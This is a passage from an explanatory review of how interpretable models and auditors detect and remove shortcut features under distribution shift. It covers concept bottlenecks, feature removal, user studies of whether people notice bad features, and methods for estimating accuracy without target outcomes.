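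Whether to refit after deleting a feature depends on what that feature was contributing. In the example with a nurse's urgency score S and a noisy blood test X₁, the model with both features predicts 0.17 X₁ + 0.67 S. Setting the weight on S to zero leaves 0.17 X₁, which has an error of 0.72 in both hospitals. Refitting gives 0.5 X₁, which lowers the error to 0.50. This helps because the urgency score carried real information about severity, and the blood test can supply some of it. In the pneumonia case, the deleted effect was itself misleading for the planned use, so the analyst would not want refitting to shift it onto wheezing.

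### Networks with one readable layer

Researchers can build one layer of an image classifier from named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to identify 200 species of bird in two stages. The first stage estimates 112 concepts from the photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second predicts the species from those estimates alone. The first stage is still a black box, but a person can read and overrule its output.

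To create a shortcut, Koh and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species always appeared against the same kind of background. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds, so a robin might move from the sky to a grassy plain. The table gives the share of birds that each network misidentified. Separate networks were trained on ordinary photographs, so the difference between the columns does not measure how much any one network's error rose under the shift.

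| Network | Ordinary photographs | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Both stages trained together | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Concepts first, then species from the estimated concepts | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Each stage trained separately on the true concepts | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck networks did worse on ordinary photographs and considerably better on those with swapped backgrounds, where they still misidentified about half of the birds. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the network sees black wings against many backgrounds in training, and no single background predicts black wings well. They do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give this protection.

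This experiment tests the design of the network rather than the usefulness of reading it, because nobody inspected the network or removed anything from it. The bottleneck networks learned from 112 extra labels per photograph. A standard network trained to predict the concepts as a side task received the same labels and had the lowest error on ordinary photographs, at 16.2%. The swapped-background comparison does not include this network, so the improvement there could come from the extra labels, the bottleneck or both.

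Another difficulty is that the labels can describe features hidden in the photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how the original annotators recorded what they saw in each photograph and how clearly they saw it. Koh and colleagues' version uses a majority vote to assign the same concepts to every photograph of a species. A bird photographed from behind may therefore have a label for the colour of its belly, which is out of sight. The network can predict that label only from other cues, including the background when each species has its own.

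A concept score can also carry information that its name does not suggest, a problem known as leakage. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. A score may contain information about the outcome that is in none of the named concepts, or information that belongs to another concept. Either form makes editing unreliable. If the score for "webbed feet" contains some information about water in the background, deleting the concept "water" removes only part of the shortcut.

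Koh and colleagues found a sign of leakage in a network that graded arthritis from knee X-rays. When they gave little weight to concept accuracy in training, replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) stresses that results depend heavily on this weight, and uses a weight of only 0.01 for the bird data.

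Using many concepts makes leakage more likely. Bénard and colleagues cite a bottleneck model that needed about 500 nonzero weights to sort images into ten classes, or about 50 concepts per class, while other researchers recommend about five. They argue that this is partly because the second stage is usually linear. If the true relation is curved, a linear model uses irrelevant concepts to compensate, which can make it harder to read. They replace the linear stage with a small sum of curves, which is more flexible but needs fewer concepts.

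In 2021, Wong, Santurkar and Madry made the last layer of ordinary networks readable without concept labels. They replaced it with a sparse linear layer, so that each class depended on a few dozen of the network's internal features instead of about two thousand. This reduced accuracy modestly. People could then look at example images for each feature and spot likely shortcuts. The work was mainly about finding shortcuts, and it provides little evidence on how much accuracy a network regains on the target distribution after someone removes them.

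Marks, Rager and colleagues did measure this for language models in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, published in 2025. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They tested it on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

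1. Break the activations down into the latents of sparse autoencoders.
2. Find the latents with the most influence on the classifier.
3. Have a person read examples for each and judge whether it concerns the profession or something irrelevant, such as gender.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

For a small model, Pythia-70M, accuracy on the balanced test rose from 62% to 88% after the removal and to 93% after retraining. A classifier trained on balanced data also reached 93%. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 68% to 76% after the removal and to 95% after retraining. Here retraining mostly helped the classifier use the profession latents better, as refitting did with the blood test, although it could instead have brought gender back through correlated latents.

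This is the clearest case of a person reading part of a model, removing a shortcut and improving the result on target data. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the shortcut was perfect in training and useless in the test, and the researchers had planted it themselves, so they knew what to look for. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a similar procedure for waterbirds and landbirds, in which researchers sort the five main concepts for each class by hand into those about the bird and the rest. With an ordinary dataset, a person reading the model doesn't know in advance which features should matter. Experiments with people test how often they notice a bad feature without that knowledge.

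### When removal makes a model worse

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy on the target distribution, even when the person reading the model has identified the feature correctly. Khani and Liang analysed this in 2021 for linear regression with fewer training cases than features. In that setting, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

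For example, suppose a patient's risk is z₁ + z₂, where z₁ measures an infection and z₂ measures kidney damage. No patient in the training data has kidney damage, so z₂ is always 0 there. Doctors order s = z₁ + z₂ tests, and the number of tests has no effect on the risk. In the training data, z₁ and s both equal the risk, so the smallest weights that fit perfectly are ½ on each. Without s, the model puts a weight of 1 on z₁.

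For target patients with kidney damage of z₂ = 1, the model without s misses the damage's entire effect and is wrong by 1. The model with s predicts ½z₁ + ½(z₁ + z₂) and is wrong by only ½, because the number of tests depends partly on kidney damage, whose effect the model never learned directly. If doctors instead ordered fewer tests for kidney patients, so that s = z₁ − z₂, the training data would be identical, but the model with s would be wrong by 1½ and removing s would help.

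Khani and Liang also prove that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even in balanced data, where every outcome occurs equally often with every value of that feature. Removing it can make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. They found similar effects in nonlinear models trained to detect toxic comments and to classify photographs of faces.

Nastl and Hardt tested a much broader form of removal in 2024. For 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they trained models on only the features that plausibly cause the outcome. In every task, models trained on all the features were more accurate in both the source and the target. The models with only causal features also lost at least as much accuracy between the two. Causal discovery algorithms, which try to find the causes from the data, did not always run, and when they did,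 they did no better than the researchers' own selection.

These results are strong evidence against a general rule of deleting every non-causal feature, but they do not show that an analyst should keep a feature that is about to fail. Many of the tasks came from TableShift, whose columns were mostly recorded the same way in source and target, so most of the non-causal features stayed useful. Removing them all also discards far more information than removing one suspicious column.

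Pichler and Hartig simulated a shift that changes how a non-causal feature relates to the other variables. Their models predicted lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Lung volume helps to predict the disease but does not cause it. When its relation to the other variables stayed the same, the models that used it did best. When the models had to predict the results of a trial whose participants were selected so that lung volume no longer varied with smoking, those without lung volume generally did better. These results are consistent with those from Nastl and Hardt's 16 real tasks if the links between non-causal features and outcomes seldom break in the kinds of survey and administrative data used in those tasks.

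### How likely a failure must be

An analyst who has found a doubtful feature usually does not know whether its link will break. Let c be the extra error that deletion causes while the link holds, and g the error that it saves once the link has broken. If the link breaks with probability p, deletion lowers the expected error when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (c + g).

In the urgency-score example, a model that uses only S has an error of 0.20 while the link holds and 1.80 after it breaks. Replacing S with the blood test gives an error of 0.50 in both cases. The replacement therefore adds 0.30 to the error while the link holds (c) and removes 1.30 after it breaks (g), so it lowers expected error if p is above 0.30/1.60, or about 0.19. The same calculation applies to the other rows.

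| Model that uses S | Error while the link holds | Error after it breaks | Error without S, after refitting | Deletion pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| S and one blood test | 0.17 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| S and twenty blood tests | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.12 |

The model with one blood test has a higher threshold than the model with S alone because it relies less on S, so removing S helps it less. The threshold is lowest with twenty tests, since the tests almost make up for the missing score. The decision also matters least with twenty tests, where a wrong choice does at most 0.056 worse than the right one, compared with 1.30 for the model that uses S alone.

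In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models with only causal features were less accurate in the target as well, so g was negative and no value of p would have justified deleting the other features. For the pneumonia model, p was close to 1, because using the model to send patients home would have broken the link between asthma and intensive care. The team could therefore be confident in the repair without any target data. People reading a model seldom have such a strong reason to expect a failure, and they can't get p from the source data. They have to rely on knowledge of how people produce and use the feature.

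The formula assumes that errors matter in proportion to their size and that the analyst cares about the average error. A hospital that could not tolerate an error of 1.80 might delete S even if p were only 0.05.

An analyst may also be able to keep the feature and relearn how it relates to the outcome in the target environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* tests this on simulated data with two features. The stable feature predicts the outcome correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature is correct 95% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% in the target. In the target, an ordinary model trained on both features was correct 10% of the time, and a model limited to the stable feature was correct 75% of the time. A model that relearned how the unstable feature relates to the outcome, without using any outcomes from the target,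 reached 89%.

It can do this because predictions from the stable feature have a known error rate. Suppose they are right for 75% of both positive cases and negative cases. If q is the true share of positives among target cases that have the unstable feature, the share predicted positive is 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q). If that share is 30%, q must be 10%. The model can then use the unstable feature as evidence of a negative outcome.

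The calculation still needs the two features to be independent given the outcome. This condition would fail if a nurse looked at the blood test before assigning the urgency score, because a misleading test result would then affect both. The method did well in one simulation that violated the condition, but on Camelyon17, a set of medical images, it performed about the same as its competitors once all were properly tuned.

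## Experiments on whether people notice a bad feature

Even when a shortcut is visible in a model, a reader may overlook it or think of a reason why it makes sense. The doctors in the pneumonia project made neither mistake, but one success does not show how often readers fail. In an experiment, researchers know in advance what is wrong with the model, so they can measure how people respond to it.

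### A price model that overvalued bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, report four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered the experiments, which means that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting any data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model:

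price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also gave some people this model and others a version with eight features. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers had invented the last apartment as a trap, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would value the same apartment with one bathroom. In ordinary apartments, extra bathrooms usually come with extra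 bedrooms, so the number of bathrooms is probably a proxy for the quality of the whole home. The invented apartment breaks that link, as a distribution shift might.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions much better than the others did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments, where participants would have done better on average by copying it. On the trap apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who did not. The gaps below are calculated from the published test statistics.

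| Experiment | People compared | Change in procedure | How much less people corrected the model if they saw its formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | none | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 598 | prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | participants estimated every price before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4 | 397 | participants did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | a message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 |

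These effects are fairly small. In the first experiment, the gap was about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million. That experiment also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 although the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model estimated its price better than people with one, whether or not the formula was visible.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that the numbers in the formula may distract people from the apartment's odd layout. The second is that people who can work out the model's prediction may write down a guess that is too high and then stay close to it, while people without the formula wrongly assume that the model accounts for the layout and write down a lower guess. The second explanation cannot fully account for the gap, which persisted in the fourth experiment,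 where nobody wrote down such a guess. The warning's effect supports the first explanation. However, for a second unusual apartment, with 350 square feet and three bathrooms, the gap was 0.35 without the warning and 0.17 with it, so the warning may have only halved the effect.

These participants had a different task from an expert who audits a model. They received a flat $1 to $2.50, and nobody asked them whether the formula was sound. An auditor would check which apartments the value of $350,000 per bathroom would be wrong for. The researchers did this themselves when they designed the traps, and they say it would have been harder with a black box. The results are therefore good evidence about people who see a formula next to each case, as a loan officer might, but weak evidence about experts who inspect a model before it goes into use.

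### Data scientists looking for faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, came closer to a real audit. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six saw the curves of an EBM, and the other five saw SHAP plots for a black-box boosted ensemble. SHAP is a post-hoc method that divides each of a model's predictions into contributions from the features.

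The researchers had put faults into the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average. An analyst who fills in missing ages with the average could create the same fault by accident. If a quarter of all people have high incomes, 2.5% of people are 38, and a third of those have high incomes, the fault adds 2.5 high earners at age 38 for every 100 people in the data. The share of high earners at that age then rises from one third to about two thirds. The model learns a spike at 38, a shortcut that would fail on correctly recorded data.

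Each participant answered a question about how age related to income. The researchers counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests as noticing the fault, but only four of the 11 noticed it. One EBM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average, the 11 participants identified 2.5 of the six problems. Only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three different names, but ten of the 11 expressed doubts when asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work.

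With so few participants, the true rate of noticing the spike could be from about 11% to 69%. If the true rate is 4 in 11 and readers notice faults independently, a team of three would catch the spike 74% of the time. But readers with similar training probably overlook similar things, so a real team would do worse.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the correct plots, and others saw plots with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared the most important. EBM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and became more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled, which is evidence in favour of interpretable models. Yet few people in any group voiced suspicion, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. Scrambling the names made no significant difference to that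 rating.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, using the same fault in the age data. One group had a boosted ensemble and no interpretability tools, but was given hints and some code for examining it. The other groups had EBM plots, SHAP plots or one of two interactive dashboards. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

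| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tools | 59% | 20 minutes |
| EBM plots | 44% | 4 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Dashboard for an EBM | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 42% | 5 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with tools scored barely higher, partly because the researchers wrote wrong options that looked right at a glance. People without tools more often wrote their own code and read the documentation. The plots may have harmed understanding mainly by making people stop early. If so, the same plots might help someone who had to spend an hour on them.

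The two studies differ on whether experience helps. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were slightly less willing to use the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not stop people from settling for a plausible answer, though it made them a little less likely to pick one that only looked right on the plot. People who suspected errors in the data gave more correct answers, but the correlation was modest (0.30) and does not show that suspicion caused them.

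### Searching without a suspect

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if people know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on data in which one class always had an irrelevant text tag, striped pattern or blurred background. Then 200 people, 51 of them machine-learning researchers or practitioners, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts.

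Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three post-hoc explanations. The first was a heat map marking the pixels that most affect the prediction. The second was a concept score, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The third was a list of the training images that most influence the prediction. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

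| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the model with the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the shortcut is unknown. The ratings support a milder conclusion, because heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating for that model from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But one-point differences may not mean much here, since warned participants who saw only predictions rated the model with the shortcut above the sound one. The ratings also don't measure how many people identified the shortcut.

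With these methods, finding an unknown shortcut is harder than testing for a suspected one because the user has to choose what to examine. Suppose a hospital's tag appears on one X-ray in a hundred. Someone who looks at heat maps for 50 random X-rays has a 61% chance of never seeing the tag, while someone who suspects it can pick out the tagged images straight away. To use concept scores, the user has to name the tag as a concept and collect examples of it. When Adebayo and colleagues left the tag out of the concepts, they could not distinguish the faulty model's scores from a sound model's.

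False alarms are also a bigger problem in an open search. Suppose a model has 85 features, one of which is a shortcut, and a reader flags 80% of shortcuts and 10% of sound features. The reader will flag about eight sound features on average, so a flagged feature has only a 9% chance of being the shortcut. If the reader instead checks a single feature that already has a 50% chance of being a shortcut, a flag raises that chance to 89%.

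Heat maps can produce such false alarms. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, they often highlighted the tag even for models that did not use it. They also largely missed the blurred background for models that used it. *Feature salience* (2026), which studied watermarks and changes in lightness, likewise reports that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is.

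An interpretable model makes part of the search easier, because a reader can go through every curve of an EBM without first choosing the right image or naming a concept. But the reader still has to recognise which curves are shortcuts, and the data scientists often failed to do so even when a question directed them to the right curve.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates some of the checking by screening text classifiers for reliance on surface cues. For a cue associated with a label, it selects the training texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these texts than when the cue is absent. For example, a classifier might mislabel negative reviews as positive 30% of the time when they contain exclamation marks and 10% of the time when they don't. With 200 reviews of each kind, a difference this large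 would almost never arise by chance.

This test works on a black box, but it needs training texts that contain the cue and don't have the associated label. A classifier that relies on a relevant word such as "excellent" could also fail the test, because some negative reviews contain that word, so someone still has to judge whether the cue is relevant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same need for judgment in image classification. A program can alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer, but the alteration points to a shortcut only if the altered feature has no causal connection to the class.

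A language model could make that judgement. Kantamneni and colleagues had one rank the latents of sparse probes by relevance, but they did not test how well it worked as an auditor.

### How the experiments compare with a real audit

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that matters for an audit.

| Study | Who looked | At what | What the researchers asked | What the researchers planted |
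|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | online workers | a linear formula, or only its predictions | estimate each price | apartments that the model overvalued |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | 11 data scientists | EBM or SHAP plots | questions about the faulty features | faults in the data |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2024 | 119 practitioners | plots, dashboards or no tools | five multiple-choice questions | wrong ages in the data |
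| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people with mixed experience | explanations of an image classifier | rate the model's readiness | a mark in the training images |

The participants mostly lacked the kind of knowledge that helped physicians find problems in hospital models. The data scientists in the 2020 interviews rated their familiarity with the census data at 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, whereas the physicians who inspected the intensive-care model knew when their own hospital had changed a blood test. In this respect, the experiments probably underestimate what experts can find.

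In another respect, these experiments may overestimate people's ability to notice a bad feature. A spike in income at exactly 38 makes no sense, and a stripe across a photograph of a dog is plainly irrelevant. Many real proxies, such as the nurse's urgency score in the hospital example, look reasonable, so a reader may be less likely to question them.

People may also overlook a bad feature when the model uses good ones too, as most real models with a shortcut do. *When more precision is worse* (2026) tested whether people recognise that an AI relies on an irrelevant scene background. When the AI used the background in addition to relevant features, participants did not seem to notice the problem, though they did not reward it either.

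The outcome a study measures also matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which people learn from explanations to predict the answers of a deliberately biased classifier that tells huskies from wolves. This measures whether people understand what the model does, but they may understand it without seeing that it is wrong. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the short formula predicted the model best but were no better at correcting it.

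In the third apartment experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula did no harm. Auditors could take a similar precaution by sketching the curve they expect for age before opening the model's plot, so that a spike at 38 would contradict their sketch. None of these experiments tested this with a whole model, but it would take an auditor only a few minutes per feature.

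## Whether the fall can be predicted in advance

Removing every suspicious feature from a model does not tell an auditor how accurate the remaining model will be on the target distribution. Grote's preference for stable models over brilliant ones assumes that someone can predict this accuracy before the outcomes are known. Reading a model might help, since a reader can work out what a formula will do with new inputs. But there are also statistical methods for forecasting accuracy, and most of them work on both interpretable and black-box models.

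### What a readable formula gives

In a linear model with weights w₁ to wₚ, the average score changes between source and target by

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₚΔₚ,

where Δᵢ is the change in the average of feature i. The hospital model that relies only on the nurses' urgency score S predicts a severity of 0.8 S. If the average urgency score rises by 0.5, the average prediction rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

This equation is exact for every shift, however the features correlate. A bank that can estimate how the average age, income and debt of its applicants will change can therefore calculate the change in its average score before anyone applies. In a logistic regression, the equation gives the exact change in the average log-odds, but only a rough guide to the change in the average probability. For an additive model, the bank needs the new distribution of each feature, because the model's curves are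 nonlinear. For a boosted ensemble, it also needs to know which values will occur together. Once the applications arrive, the linear model loses this advantage, because the bank can run a black box on them and average its outputs.

The calculation predicts the model's output, but the error also depends on the true outcomes. Suppose urgency scores at a new hospital average 0.5 instead of 0, with the same spread as before. The table gives four possible reasons, assuming all quantities are normally distributed.

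| What happened at the new hospital | Average true severity | Average prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity for any given score is the same as before (covariate shift) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Patients are sicker, and nurses score them as before (label shift) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Patients are as before, and nurses give everyone half a point more | 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Patients are as before, and staff score by how busy the ward is | 0 | 0.4 | 1.96 |

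The urgency scores have exactly the same distribution in all four rows, and so do the predictions, so nobody can tell the rows apart by studying the inputs, the formula or both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the source and of the target inputs, an analyst can calculate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) in the target. It also gives a case where covariate shift and label shift produce identical inputs but different errors for every classifier, so no method can estimate the error correctly under both.

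An analyst therefore has to find out how staff assign the scores. The short formula shows that this is the only thing to check, whereas a model with a hundred inputs would require a similar check for each one.

A model with more features can provide a warning that the one-feature model lacks. In the source data, the blood test and the urgency score have a correlation of 0.63. If staff start to score urgency by how busy the ward is, the correlation drops to zero, and the hospital can detect this without knowing any outcomes. The drop does not show which of the two measurements has failed, but users of the one-feature model would miss it unless they kept monitoring the blood test, which their model does not use.

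### Estimating accuracy without target outcomes

The oldest method, importance weighting, reweights the source outcomes to match the target population. If a model is right for 90% of homeowners and 70% of students, and students go from 10% of applicants to 50%, its accuracy should drop from 88% to 80%. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, such methods usually assume that P(Y|X) stays the same.

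Garg and colleagues propose a method based on the model's confidence, which for a classifier is usually the probability it assigns to its predicted answer. The analyst sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's error rate on source cases. The share of target cases below the same threshold is the estimated target error rate. For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of source cases, and 10% of source cases have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of target cases fall below 0.7, the estimated target accuracy is 75%.

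Another method trains the model twice from different random starting points and uses the rate at which the two versions disagree on target cases as the estimated error. This estimate is too low when the two versions make mostly the same mistakes. For example, two networks that both relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays could make the same errors and so agree on nearly every image.

Garg and colleagues tested these methods on neural networks for images and text. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The simplest method, in the first results column, uses the model's average confidence as its estimate of accuracy.

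| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Animals, with kinds missing from the training data | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, with kinds missing from the training data | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

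The threshold method does well in the first four rows and badly in the last two, where the target contains new kinds of animal or object. By comparison, an analyst with the outcomes of 100 random target cases would misjudge an accuracy of 80% by about 3 points on average, whatever the kind of shift. Estimation without outcomes is therefore most useful where outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, as with two-year loans.

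Garg and colleagues also prove that the threshold method can track the failure of a shortcut in a simple linear model. Suppose a core feature is spread evenly from 0 to 10 for one class and from 0 to −10 for the other. A shortcut feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the sign of the core feature in 90% of source cases. The classifier adds four times the shortcut to the core feature and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Its confidence grows with the absolute value of the total.

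- If the shortcut matches, the total has a size of at least 4 and the prediction is right.
- If the shortcut does not match, the prediction is wrong when the core feature is smaller than 4 in size, which happens in 40% of these cases. The total is smaller than 2 in size when the core feature is between 2 and 6, which also happens in 40% of them.

A threshold of 2 therefore estimates the source error rate correctly, since both the error rate and the share of low-confidence cases are 4%. If the shortcut matches in only half of the target cases, both rise to 20%, and the estimate is still exact. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the core feature determines the class in both environments, so P(Y|X) is the same in both.

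The method fails if the core feature also becomes weaker. If that feature reaches only 5 in the target, the classifier is wrong in 40% of cases, but the method estimates 30%.

Recent methods estimate target error more precisely, but under assumptions that the analyst still cannot check without outcomes. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) finds the distribution closest to the source that matches selected statistics of the target inputs. Across several shifts, its estimates of target error were 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. It also identifies the features responsible for the change in performance, provided that only a few features shift. An analyst can thus get some of the diagnosis expected from a readable model without reading the model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) deals with image classifiers and is limited to covariate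 shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses a harder case, in which the population changes and faults also appear in the data. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients while its new laboratory system records results in different units.

None of these studies tests whether accuracy is easier to estimate for interpretable models than for black boxes. The threshold method needs only a confidence score, which both logistic regression and deep networks provide.

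### Equal in the source, different in the target

On the benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy tended to have higher target accuracy, but that trend cannot predict which of two models with the same source accuracy will do better in the target. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such models can behave very differently in the target. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict equally well on held-out source data. Which one it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights.

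In a structural failure, unlike in underspecification, the most accurate model on the source data is a faulty one. One skin cancer network relied on ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on the source data has to use them. Every retrained version would then have the same fault, and removing it would lower source accuracy. In an underspecified problem, a sound model can be as accurate on the source data as a faulty one, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

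D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found it in all four areas. They changed only details that left source accuracy the same, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy between groups of cases, some used deliberately shifted data, and others altered one detail of a case to see whether the output changed when it should not.

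An analyst can judge how far to trust a forecast by retraining the model several times and comparing the versions on a stress test. If ten versions lose between 2 and 15 points, source accuracy is a poor guide to how much the deployed version will lose. If all ten lose 3 points, chance in training has little effect on the loss, but the versions may still share a structural fault that the stress test does not detect.

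Small models can be underspecified too, and D'Amour and colleagues include simple ones among their examples. The one-feature hospital model is also underspecified if the blood test and the urgency score are equally noisy, because which one it uses is then a matter of chance. Readability helps predict the fall in this case, because anyone can see which feature the model uses. With a deep network, the analyst would need a stress test that happened to separate the two features.

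Averaging several models also reduces the role of luck, though it makes the result harder to interpret. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained neural networks to choose actions in a simulated environment and kept those that behaved identically there but gave different importance to the inputs. When the environment changed, ensembles of these networks were more robust than single networks.

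### Near-optimal models after a small shift

For some small models, researchers can examine the whole Rashomon set, meaning every model whose loss is close to the best. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents the first program that lists all near-optimal sparse trees for a dataset. Its loss is the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. In the COMPAS dataset, about a trillion trees came within 15% of the best loss at one setting of the penalty.

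Xin and colleagues tested how a set of well-performing trees responds to a shift by deleting 1% of the respondents from a survey about restaurant coupons. In one test, they chose the deleted respondents from frequent visitors to expensive restaurants, and in another, from people with incomes of at least $12,500. Trees that did well on the full data usually did well on the remaining data, though the best tree could change.

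This is mostly arithmetic, since deleting 1% of the cases can change any tree's error rate by only about one percentage point. The theorem for larger deletions gives a weaker guarantee as more cases are deleted, and it weakens quickly. If the best tree has a loss of 0.25 and 1% of the cases are deleted, the theorem guarantees that the new best tree's loss before the deletion was within 8% of the old best tree's. If 10% are deleted, it guarantees only that the loss was within 80%.

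Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a similar result for covariate shift when the loss lies between 0 and 1. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If a model's loss in the source is within ε/2 of the best model's, and the divergence between source and target is at most ε²/8, then its loss in the target is within ε of the best model's there.

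1. By a classical inequality due to Pinsker, a divergence of at most ε²/8 means that the share of any group of cases changes by at most ε/4.
2. The average loss of any fixed model therefore changes by at most ε/4.
3. The chosen model's loss may rise by ε/4 while a rival's falls by ε/4, so the distance to the best model grows by at most ε/2.

The condition allows only tiny shifts. For ε = 0.1, the divergence may be at most 0.00125. For a single feature with a standard normal distribution, the mean may then move by no more than 0.05 standard deviations. With 25 independent features that all shift equally, each may move by only 0.01. In the hospital example, the urgency score moved by 0.45 standard deviations. The smallest usable ε for that shift is 0.89, which guarantees only that a classifier within 45 percentage points of the best will stay within 89 points of the best.

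The theorem bounds the distance to the new best model, not the fall in accuracy. Hsu and colleagues warn that a shift can make the task harder for every model. The second step does limit the fall for shifts this small, to 2.5 points when ε is 0.1. But that limit holds for any fixed model, including a deep network, so it gives no reason to prefer a sparse tree.

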